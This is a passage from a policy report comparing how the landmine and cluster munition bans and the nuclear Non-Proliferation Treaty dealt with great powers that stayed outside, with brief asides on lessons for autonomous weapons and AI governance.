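| Mines: main duties | Make mines detectable; fence and mark minefields or use mines that destroy themselves | Never use, make, transfer or keep mines; destroy stocks in four years and clear land in ten |
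| Mines: members | More than 100 states, including all five powers | 162 states, none of the five powers |
| Cluster munitions: date | Talks failed in November 2011 | May 2008 |
| Cluster munitions: main duties | The draft banned only those made before 1980, with safeguards on the rest | Never use, make, transfer or keep them |
| Cluster munitions: members | No protocol to join | 112 states, none of the five powers |

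The mines protocol was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. American forces already had mines that destroyed themselves, so the main requirement changed little for them. States that lacked the technology could put off compliance for nine years, and China and Pakistan did so. Membership also did not stop the powers from laying mines. India and Pakistan both joined in 1999. During their military standoff that began in December 2001, India laid about two million mines along the border, and Pakistan laid many too. The protocol permitted this as long as they marked and fenced the fields. It has bound Russia since 2005, but Russian forces have still mined large parts of Ukraine.

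Still, the protocol had some effect. In 1996 China announced that it would stop exporting mines that did not meet the new standards, which it had helped to write. When the first Trump administration loosened American landmine policy in 2020, the Department of Defense still told its commanders to meet their obligations under the protocol. Presidents have repeatedly reversed limits voluntarily adopted from the stricter treaty, but none has tried to leave the protocol, though that may only be because its weaker rules are easy to follow.

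The failure to agree on a cluster munitions protocol in 2011 is more awkward for supporters of the separate treaties. The United States, Russia, China and India were prepared to negotiate one, and American officials said the draft would immediately prohibit more than two million of their own weapons. About fifty states, most of which had joined or signed the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft. They argued that a UN text allowing the newer weapons would give legal cover to weapons they had just outlawed.

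By comparison, members of the 2008 treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions from their own stocks, according to Mines Action Canada, a member of the international campaign against both weapons. By number, the draft would have covered more than that in the United States alone. But a cluster munition made before 1980 was already over thirty years old, and the Pentagon would probably have scrapped most of them anyway. The draft would also have left all five powers free to build new ones. The fifty states may well have made the right choice, but as a result the powers have no treaty obligation specific to cluster munitions.

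The order of events mattered. In 1996 the powers accepted a modest rule on landmines, and the willing states then went further on their own. With cluster munitions, the strict treaty came first, and its members then refused to accept a weaker one.

### What the five powers have done since

The Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, both annual surveys, cover members and non-members. The stockpile figures below are rough estimates from older editions, because none of the five governments publishes a full inventory.

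| Power | Use of antipersonnel mines | Production | Estimated stock of mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost none since 1991 | None since 1997 | 3 million | Sent to Ukraine from 2023; buying from Israel; unverified allegations of use in Iran |
| Russia | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | Active | 26 million | Used in Ukraine; some supplied by North Korea |
| China | None reported in recent years | Has not promised to stop | 5 million | No recent use reported |
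| India | No use by the army reported since 2002 | Active | 4 to 5 million | No recent use reported |
| Pakistan | No use by the army reported since 2002 | Has not promised to stop | 6 million | Reports or allegations of use |

The record on mines is better than the treaty's membership suggests. From mid-2024 to October 2025, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded new use by only four governments outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. More than fifty states have made antipersonnel mines, but only twelve, all non-members, remain on the campaign's list of producers. Four of those, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appear to be making or developing them now. The United States, which is also outside the treaty, was one of the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024, with Germany and the European Union.

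Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a fall in production, a virtual end to transfers, and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Members destroyed those mines, so their destruction is evidence about members. The decline in transfers is better evidence of an effect on outsiders, because several non-members had been large exporters. But the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in the same month Human Rights Watch made this argument.

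Countries outside the cluster munition treaty, by contrast, still use the weapons it bans. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation that clears mines, lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The Pakistani news site Nukta reports that none of the countries known to have used them in 2025 belongs to the treaty, and also mentions allegations against Israel, Pakistan and the United States. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), researchers could not verify claims that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran in 2026.

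Transfers of cluster munitions also continue. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest survey, describes a three-year contract from September 2025 under which Israel will make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a further planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026).

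By contrast, researchers have not confirmed a single case of a member of the cluster munition treaty using, making or transferring cluster munitions after joining. This is partly the selection problem that von Stein described, since most of the governments that signed didn't expect to need the weapon. Thailand has joined the landmine ban but not the cluster munition ban. In its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, it used cluster munitions while accusing Cambodia, which has also joined the landmine ban, of laying antipersonnel mines. Cambodia denied laying them. Membership seems to have made some difference to what each government was willing to be seen doing.

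### American policy under six presidents

The United States came closest to following the mine ban from outside, but it never firmly committed to doing so. George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on exports in 1992, before there was a treaty. Bill Clinton, whose negotiators walked out of the treaty talks in Oslo, later said that the country would join by 2006 if the army could find alternatives to the mines. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 and decided to phase out only the mines that don't self-destruct.

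Barack Obama's administration moved back towards the treaty in 2014, promising not to produce or acquire any more antipersonnel mines and not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's disturbing legacy on landmines*, the Trump administration replaced this policy in January 2020 with one that allowed both production and use in future wars. Joe Biden restored most of Obama's limits in June 2022, then broke them by sending mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed things that could slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

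On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now the Department of War, rescinded the instructions implementing Biden's policy and gave officials 90 days to recommend a new one. The Daily Herald reports that the new approach removes the geographic limits and leaves any restriction on use to case-by-case decisions.

Amnesty International USA has described the United States as "functionally" following several of the treaty's provisions, though not the ban on use. That was a fair description for much of the past three decades, but compliance depended on who was president. Hegseth could change US policy with a memo, while a treaty member that wants to withdraw has to give six months' notice, explain its reasons to the UN and usually win a vote in parliament.

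### The case that the norm reached outsiders

The political scientist Adam Bower made the fullest case for the treaty's influence on outsiders in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argued that a treaty the great powers oppose can still change what governments consider acceptable, and that this affects states that never join. Members meet every year, report on themselves and condemn new use by anyone. The rule is simple and has no exceptions, so journalists and campaigners can apply it to a non-member as easily as to a member. Officials in a non-member state then have to explain why their country still needs the weapon, and may decide that keeping it isn't worth the trouble.

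This differs from a norm cascade, in which governments adopt a rule largely because others have, since the outsiders that interested Bower did not adopt the treaty. Part of the evidence for it is what they say. China has voted since 2005 for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, while keeping its mines. Laos, another non-member, announced in November 2024 that it would send the members a voluntary report, its first since 2011. Governments don't usually make excuses for conduct they consider normal, yet when Biden's officials sent mines to Ukraine they called it a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

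Armed groups are also outsiders, because only states can join the mine ban treaty. Since 1997, at least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using antipersonnel mines, most by signing a pledge written by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation. But between January 2024 and October 2025, no group made a new promise, and armed groups in more than ten countries laid mines.

The cluster munitions treaty also affected a company in a country that had refused to join. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and other investors in member states sold their shares in manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced that it would stop, citing weak orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. An AI coalition would hope to influence developers in much the same way. But the effect lasted less than a decade. The American government has now ordered cluster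 munitions from Israel, which had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production.

#### Objections

The first difficulty for Bower's argument is that the export moratoria came before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused them. The United States adopted its moratorium in 1992, Russia announced a partial one in 1994, and China followed in 1996. A possible reply is that the same campaign produced both the moratoria and the treaty, and that the treaty made the moratoria harder to reverse. The American moratorium did last 32 years, through administrations that had no wish to join the treaty, but nobody can say how long it would have lasted without one.

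Sceptics also doubt that the powers gave up anything they wanted. American troops fought in Afghanistan and Iraq for most of two decades and laid almost no antipersonnel mines, but an army that patrols on foot and controls the air has little use for minefields. In South Korea, where American commanders did think mines were important, every president kept the right to use them. China, India and Pakistan have fought no long ground war against another state since 1997. Their restraint has therefore required little sacrifice, and it would be unwise to rely on it in a crisis.

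The contrast between the two weapons supports the sceptics. The two treaties have the same design, many of the same members and the same campaigners, so outsiders should have treated the weapons alike if they were responding mainly to stigma. Instead, armies with few other ways to strike spread-out troops and vehicles kept using cluster munitions. Weaker stigma could also explain the difference, since the cluster munition treaty is eleven years younger and has fifty fewer members. But Russia has used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine, even though the norm against landmines is older and stronger.

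The mine ban probably made some non-members more reluctant to use, sell or make mines, particularly the United States, whose officials cared about the opinion of allies that had joined. The ban added a little political pressure against mines, but far too little to stop governments that expected a large military benefit from them, as Russia did in Ukraine and Myanmar's generals have every year since the surveys began.

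### When members began to leave

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). On 18 March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban as well. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. On 1 April, Finland announced that it also planned to leave the mine ban.

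The three Baltic states gave formal notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. These were the treaty's first withdrawals. Each took effect six months after notice, so all five countries were out by late February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines again, and Al Jazeera reported in October 2026 that Finland was seeking a million of them.

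Ukraine belongs to the mine ban but is at war, and under the treaty a withdrawal can't take effect until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension and asked Ukraine to stay engaged. In 1997 the United States had asked for an easier exit for states at war, among other changes. If the negotiators had agreed, Ukraine could have left lawfully, but any other member could also have left when it most wanted mines.

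Accounts differ on how many mines Ukraine has used. In 2025, the campaign's researchers reported growing signs of use but said the scale was unclear, while the Daily Herald put the number in the tens of thousands. The 2026 survey found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026).

#### Did Russia undo the treaty from outside?

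Russia never joined the mine ban, and after it invaded a neighbour and mined it, five of the states on its border gave up the ban. These withdrawals don't prove that a ban without the main rival can't last, because the governments most exposed to Russia had always been the least committed. Four of the five had stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty from the start, and Finland and Poland didn't join the mine ban until 2012.

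The timing complicates this explanation. By 2025, Russia had been outside the treaty for 28 years and laying mines in Ukraine for three. In January 2024, nearly two years into the war, Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty and advised against leaving. Their commander said the army had more efficient and modern weapons. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no need to withdraw then. The ministers decided otherwise three months later. They cited the region's worsening security, but it had hardly worsened enough since December to explain the change. Doubts about American protection after Trump's return to office seem a likelier reason, although the ministers didn't give it.

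Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties. It was among at least 22 members that voiced concern about the withdrawals in 2025. Lebanon joined the mine ban although its southern neighbour, Israel, has not. Having a hostile non-member next door evidently makes it harder for a state to stay, but does not by itself determine whether it will.

The United States also damaged the landmine treaty by sending mines to Ukraine, which helped a friendly member state break it. A coalition on AI would face the same problem if one of its closest partners stayed outside and offered members a technology they had promised not to use.

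Most members have stayed in the mine ban treaty. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives the current membership as 162, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined and five states left. The departures matter more than their number because the states that left were among the few whose membership showed that the rule could hold under pressure. Finland, for example, has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, so the ban constrained it in a way that it does not constrain Tonga.

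The remaining members also reacted mildly. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called their response "relatively muted", and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged them to condemn the withdrawals loudly and clearly. Many of these members are allies of the countries that left and sympathised with their reasons. Members that won't criticise one another have little reason to expect their criticism to influence countries outside the treaty.

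Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether the bans changed the powers that stayed out. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the total to new use, production and acquisition. But much of the latest increase came in Syria, where people were returning to land that the combatants had mined years earlier. Even if every government complied fully from now on, casualties would stay high for a long time.

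The cluster munitions treaty has held up better among its members, and only Lithuania has left. But in the official review paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), members acknowledged that fewer states were joining and that non-members were still using, transferring and producing the weapons.

### The same choice over autonomous weapons

Governments now have to choose between the two methods for autonomous weapons, which depend on AI to select and attack targets without a further human decision. Members of the UN convention agreed in November 2013 to discuss these weapons, and held talks for thirteen years under the consensus rule. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

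On 21 November 2026 the governments finally agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

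More than 120 governments have said they want a binding treaty. Campaigners, including several veterans of the landmine talks, have long argued that the willing states should negotiate one elsewhere, either on their own or through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Negotiations through the General Assembly produced the 2017 nuclear weapons ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

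The landmine record gives these campaigners some encouragement. A separate treaty could set a clear standard, discourage investors and make allied governments uneasy about buying the weapons. But it would probably influence outsiders less than the mine ban did. Deminers can often tell who made a mine they dig up, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that nobody can read from the wreckage. Armies also expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines, and the countries that have just left the mine ban would be unlikely to sign.

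Consensus talks, by contrast, could easily produce a text that bans only weapons none of the powers plans to build. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as only those that nobody can stop once launched, which hardly any army would want.

Governments that want a strict ban might still do better to let the experts finish. Canada began the Ottawa process five months after the powers had accepted the mines protocol, so the powers were already under some obligation when the stricter treaty followed. Armies are buying these weapons now, and waiting until 2028 will make them more reluctant to give them up. But if the willing states write their own treaty first, they may end up rejecting the only text that Russia and the United States would sign, as they did in 2011.

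## How did the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bring rivals in?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. In the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, each other's main enemy, settled the core of the text between themselves and then asked everyone else to sign. The landmine ban instead began with willing governments, which hoped the great powers would follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Almost every country has since joined. The exceptions include four countries with nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and then left.

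### How two enemies wrote it

Ireland had asked the United Nations for such a treaty since 1958, and the General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961. An eighteen-nation disarmament committee, which the two superpowers chaired jointly, negotiated the treaty in Geneva. Five members came from each superpower's alliance, and the other eight, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Sweden, belonged to neither. France refused to take its seat, and China had no seat because the government in Taiwan still represented China at the UN.

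The main obstacle to the treaty was an American plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed jointly by several NATO countries. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) explains that the Soviet Union could not accept any step that might bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a treaty, and between 1964 and 1966 the American and Soviet governments worked out a private agreement on nuclear sharing within NATO.

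The United States agreed that nuclear states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out a nuclear-armed fleet owned jointly by NATO members. In return, the Soviet Union stopped contesting NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. The United States kept nuclear bombs under American guard in West Germany and other allied countries, for allied aircraft to carry if war broke out, and it consulted its allies on nuclear planning. American officials held that the treaty did not forbid this, and Soviet officials chose not to argue. The American concession was smaller than it looks, because several allies had already lost interest in the fleet and Johnson had largely stopped pushing for it.

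In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts to the committee. They left the article on inspections blank, because West Germany and its neighbours already had a European inspectorate and did not want a second one. Among the other members, Mexico won a stronger right to civilian nuclear technology and a binding article on disarmament, and Italy helped limit the treaty's first term to 25 years. But nobody reopened the agreement on NATO. The General Assembly endorsed the finished text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

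The NPT therefore also began with a small group, but unlike in the G7 or the Ottawa process, that group consisted of rivals.

### Why their interests met

Scholars have usually explained the treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to stay without nuclear weapons, or as a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that coercion and voluntary acceptance could not have worked without each other. The superpowers had to coerce some states, but they could manage this only because most states complied voluntarily.

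The superpowers needed to collude because they competed for allies. Suppose Washington threatens to withdraw its protection from an ally that is building a bomb. If Moscow is ready to befriend that ally, the United States may lose it without stopping the bomb. Each superpower would also prefer the other to bear the burden of enforcement. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68*, note that the superpowers colluded both to share this burden and to avoid being exploited by each other. In 1977, for example, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site. Western governments pressured South Africa, and it abandoned the site.

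Voluntary compliance mattered because the two superpowers could not police a hundred would-be nuclear powers. Many countries wanted the bomb mainly in case a neighbour got it. If they expected the superpowers to restrain that neighbour, they could forgo the bomb themselves, which left the superpowers with fewer states to restrain.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' common interest to bad experiences with their own allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China, which had received Soviet nuclear help in the 1950s, was openly hostile to Moscow by the time it tested a bomb in 1964. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in the forum, thinks this puts too much weight on France and China. He attributes the agreement more to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the superpowers' ability by then to destroy each other, which gave both a reason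 to stabilise Europe.

Nuti also points out that both governments put non-proliferation aside when they had something more important to gain. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan had a usable weapon within about a decade.

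On either account, the superpowers agreed because the treaty restricted other countries without requiring either superpower to give up any warheads. If the same logic holds for AI, the United States and China should find it easiest to agree on keeping dangerous models away from third parties, such as terrorists or smaller states, and hardest to agree on anything that slows their own developers.

### What each side promised

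The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear state.

| Subject | The five nuclear states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep them, but must not give them to anyone or help others make them | Must not make or acquire them |
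| Inspections | No duty to accept any, though all five have offered some | Must accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| Civilian technology | Should help other members obtain it | Have a right to it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith towards it | Must do the same |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The inspections, which diplomats call safeguards, work much like an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check its records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and tries to notice quickly if that much goes missing. It has no power to punish anyone, so its 35-member board can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which may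 impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

The same offer did not suit every country, and the United States supplemented it. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe the nuclear regime as one treaty for everybody plus separate security guarantees, most of them American. They argue that founders combine the two because a single offer to all has to be generous enough for the most reluctant state the founder wants, and so gives the others more than they need to join.

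Suppose eight governments would sign a treaty in return for benefits worth 1 each, a ninth wants 4, and a tenth wants 20. A single offer that attracts the first nine must give each of them 4, for a total of 36. A modest treaty for the eight and a private deal with the ninth would take only 12, though the founder would have to negotiate twice. Adding the tenth would take another 20, so the founder may well leave it out.

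West Germany and Japan were in the ninth state's position. Both had the industry to build nuclear weapons and reason to fear the Soviet Union. American protection made it easier for them to sign. Later, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine received security guarantees from the nuclear states when they joined, according to a Belarusian statement in a United Nations (1995) record. All three gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The promises to Ukraine did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or invading the rest of the country in 2022, so the next government offered such promises will probably ask for more.

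The disarmament promise has no deadline. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, as Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) recounts, so the non-nuclear states could no longer make renewal depend on progress toward disarmament. American and Russian stocks shrank enormously after the Cold War, but the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* reports that Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep observing that treaty's main limits for a year and said he would seek wider talks that include China. It also reports that China is greatly enlarging its own arsenal. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is deep for a country such as Japan but shallow for the five nuclear states.

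### Why some outsiders joined and others did not

The states that caused the most concern do not fit the pattern we would expect if helping to write a rule made a state much more likely to accept it. Under that pattern, states on the Geneva committee would have joined the treaty early, and absent states would have joined late or never.

| State | Part in the drafting | Status on offer | Main security worry | What it did |
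|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Shut out | Nuclear | Both superpowers in the 1960s, neither so acutely by 1991 | Joined in March 1992 |
| France | Left its seat empty | Nuclear | The Soviet Union, and doubts about American protection | Joined in August 1992 |
| India | Committee member | Non-nuclear | China, then also Pakistan | Never joined; tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | None on the committee; voted for the text at the UN | Non-nuclear | India | Never joined; tested in 1998 |
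| Israel | None on the committee; voted for the text at the UN | Non-nuclear | Hostile neighbours with larger populations | Never joined; has not admitted having weapons |
| North Korea | None | Non-nuclear | South Korea and the United States | Joined in 1985, left in 2003, tested in 2006 |

India had the best chance to influence the text. It sat on the committee throughout, and in 1965 it helped draft the UN resolution that set out the treaty's guiding principles, including a fair balance of duties between the nuclear states and the rest. Indian diplomats concluded that the superpowers had ignored this balance. India also had a pressing security problem, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India asked the great powers for protection against nuclear attack but got no guarantee it found convincing.

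China first tested a nuclear device 26 months before the treaty's cut-off date, and India did so more than seven years after it. China could therefore join and keep its weapons, while India would have to dismantle its own even though neighbouring China stayed armed. A government in that position would probably have refused to join regardless of how the superpowers had consulted it. Brazil was also on the committee and didn't join the treaty until 1998, after it had ended its nuclear rivalry with Argentina.

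India did object to how others made the rules, and Indian ministers later called the result "nuclear apartheid". India could speak in the negotiations but had no veto, so it could not change the cut-off date. The countries that controlled the drafting shaped the terms India rejected, so its objections to the terms and to the process can't be completely separated. In 2008, a waiver from a group of nuclear exporters gave India access to civilian nuclear trade without changing its status under the treaty.

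Pakistan's reasons for staying out were simpler. Its governments said they would join if India did. Any objections it had to the text did not stop it from voting in favour in 1968, and it started its weapons programme in earnest after losing a war to India in 1971. It was also the most damaging outsider, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

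With Israel, the United States settled for partial compliance. Historians believe that in 1969 Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Washington would stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty, and that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Maddux and Macdonald's forum, which reviews research on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, describes a similar American approach to all three, in which the United States tried to keep a bomb hidden and untested when it couldn't prevent one.

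North Korea had no part in drafting the treaty either, but it joined, apparently because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying reactors. When inspectors began work in 1992, their measurements did not match North Korea's plutonium declaration. North Korea had joined for the benefits and cheated. Its later fear of the United States may have been real, but one would also expect cheating from a state that signs under pressure from an ally and doesn't want the rule.

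#### China before and after 1992

China is the most useful case because others shut it out of the drafting and it later joined. According to CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, Beijing in the 1970s regarded the treaty as a conspiracy by the two superpowers to prevent other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That view largely matches Coe and Vaynman's theory.

China's position then changed in stages. After Mao Zedong's death, its leaders wanted foreign trade and technology, including nuclear power stations. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China joined the IAEA in 1984, eight years before it joined the treaty, and voluntarily placed civilian facilities under inspection. Chinese officials could therefore work inside the agency without first accepting the treaty they had denounced.

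France announced in June 1991 that it would sign the treaty. In August the Chinese premier, Li Peng, told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had also decided to sign "in principle", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. Beijing was trying to escape its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and after France's announcement it would have been the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

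Exclusion from the drafting therefore did not keep China out permanently, though it may have delayed its entry. France, which had chosen not to take part and had no grievance about being shut out, joined five months after China. If resentment had been the main reason for China's absence, we would expect China to have joined well after France.

China's conduct changed more slowly than its legal status. In the early 1980s it appears to have given Pakistan the design of a bomb. Libya later bought a copy from Khan's network, and the documents it handed over when it gave up its programme in 2003 and 2004 were partly in Chinese. China joined the treaty in 1992, but a Chinese state company still sold Pakistan about 5,000 specialised magnets for enrichment machines in the mid-1990s. In May 1996, facing possible American sanctions, China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to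 inspectors. The next year it issued detailed export regulations and told Washington that it would start no new nuclear projects with Iran. American companies could sell China reactors only once the president had certified that China was behaving responsibly, which he did in January 1998.

In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros gave much of the credit for these changes to American pressure and incentives. The treaty still helped, because American officials could ask China to honour a promise it had already made. China also began to present itself as a model member. In a 2002 statement published by the Acronym Institute, it said it was the first of the five nuclear states to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In 2025 Chinese diplomats credited the treaty with an "irreplaceable contribution" to preventing proliferation (Chinese Ministry of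 Foreign Affairs, *Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by Delegation of China at the Third Session*, 2025).

China's decision to join the treaty gives some support to the idea that it could adopt AI rules that others wrote first. But China took 24 years to join and about five more to tighten its nuclear export controls. It also got unusually good terms, since it joined as one of five recognized nuclear-weapon states and could keep building warheads. To get the same result, an AI forum would have to offer China the same status as the United States.

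### Does the treaty restrain its members?

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. His forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, though the treaty's supporters often cite the contrast. Most countries never wanted a bomb, so they could sign without giving up anything they wanted.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's preferences from the treaties it had joined, then compared NPT members with non-members whose preferences looked similar. The members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises their explanation, which is that inspections and information-sharing make cheating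 riskier and that a treaty can strengthen opponents of the bomb inside a government.

Von Stein's objection to the IMF studies also applies here, because the data don't capture leaders' private intentions about nuclear weapons. Very few states remain outside the treaty for comparison. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes mixed results across 13 statistical studies and questions whether such studies can determine the treaty's effect on proliferation at all.

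Coe and Vaynman instead collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found the pattern their theory predicts and concluded that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially. If they are right, comparing members with non-members will understate the regime's effect, because the superpowers pressed non-members too, and a non-member might give up its programme because its neighbour has signed.

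According to the first of the two CSIS essays, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true of finished weapons, but North Korea, the only country to have left the treaty, separated plutonium while it was still a member, and Iraq hid a large programme until its defeat in 1991. Inspections seem to force a government determined to get nuclear weapons either to build them in secret, which is slow, or to leave the treaty, which warns other countries.

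### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran, a member since 1970, may become the second country to leave the treaty. Its case shows how much a member's compliance can depend on what the great powers do outside the treaty. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed the government's secret uranium enrichment. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, Iran limited enrichment and accepted closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the agreement after the United States withdrew in 2018, but reduced its compliance as the United States tightened sanctions.

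Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has had no access to the key sites since the first attacks, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's government argues that nobody can expect routine inspections while the country remains under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

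The members' review conference, held roughly every five years, broke down over the same dispute after diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks in New York. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted that the final document say Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. The two previous conferences had also failed, in 2015 because the United States objected to a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and in 2022 because Russia objected to wording on an occupied Ukrainian power station.

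A treaty that includes rivals lets each of them block a joint statement. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The deadlocks did not change any country's legal duties, which may explain why governments felt able to let them happen.

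Iran has not decided whether to leave the treaty. In September its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that this would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). Members of parliament have submitted a withdrawal bill. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. The same report mentions Trump's statement that he had discussed keeping Iran from the bomb with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The nuclear powers apparently still share some interest in preventing proliferation. Petrovics (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that cooperation against proliferation between the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years but would still serve all three.

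### A ban written without the nuclear states

Frustration over the disarmament promise led other governments to try the method used for the landmine treaty. In 2017, at talks that the General Assembly had authorised, they wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, having, using or threatening to use them. On 7 July, 122 countries voted for the text. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

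All nine nuclear-armed states could have attended the talks, but they chose to stay away, as the organisers knew they would. China, India and Pakistan had abstained in the vote to hold the talks, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had voted against. On the day the resulting treaty was adopted, the American, British and French governments announced that they did not intend ever to join it.

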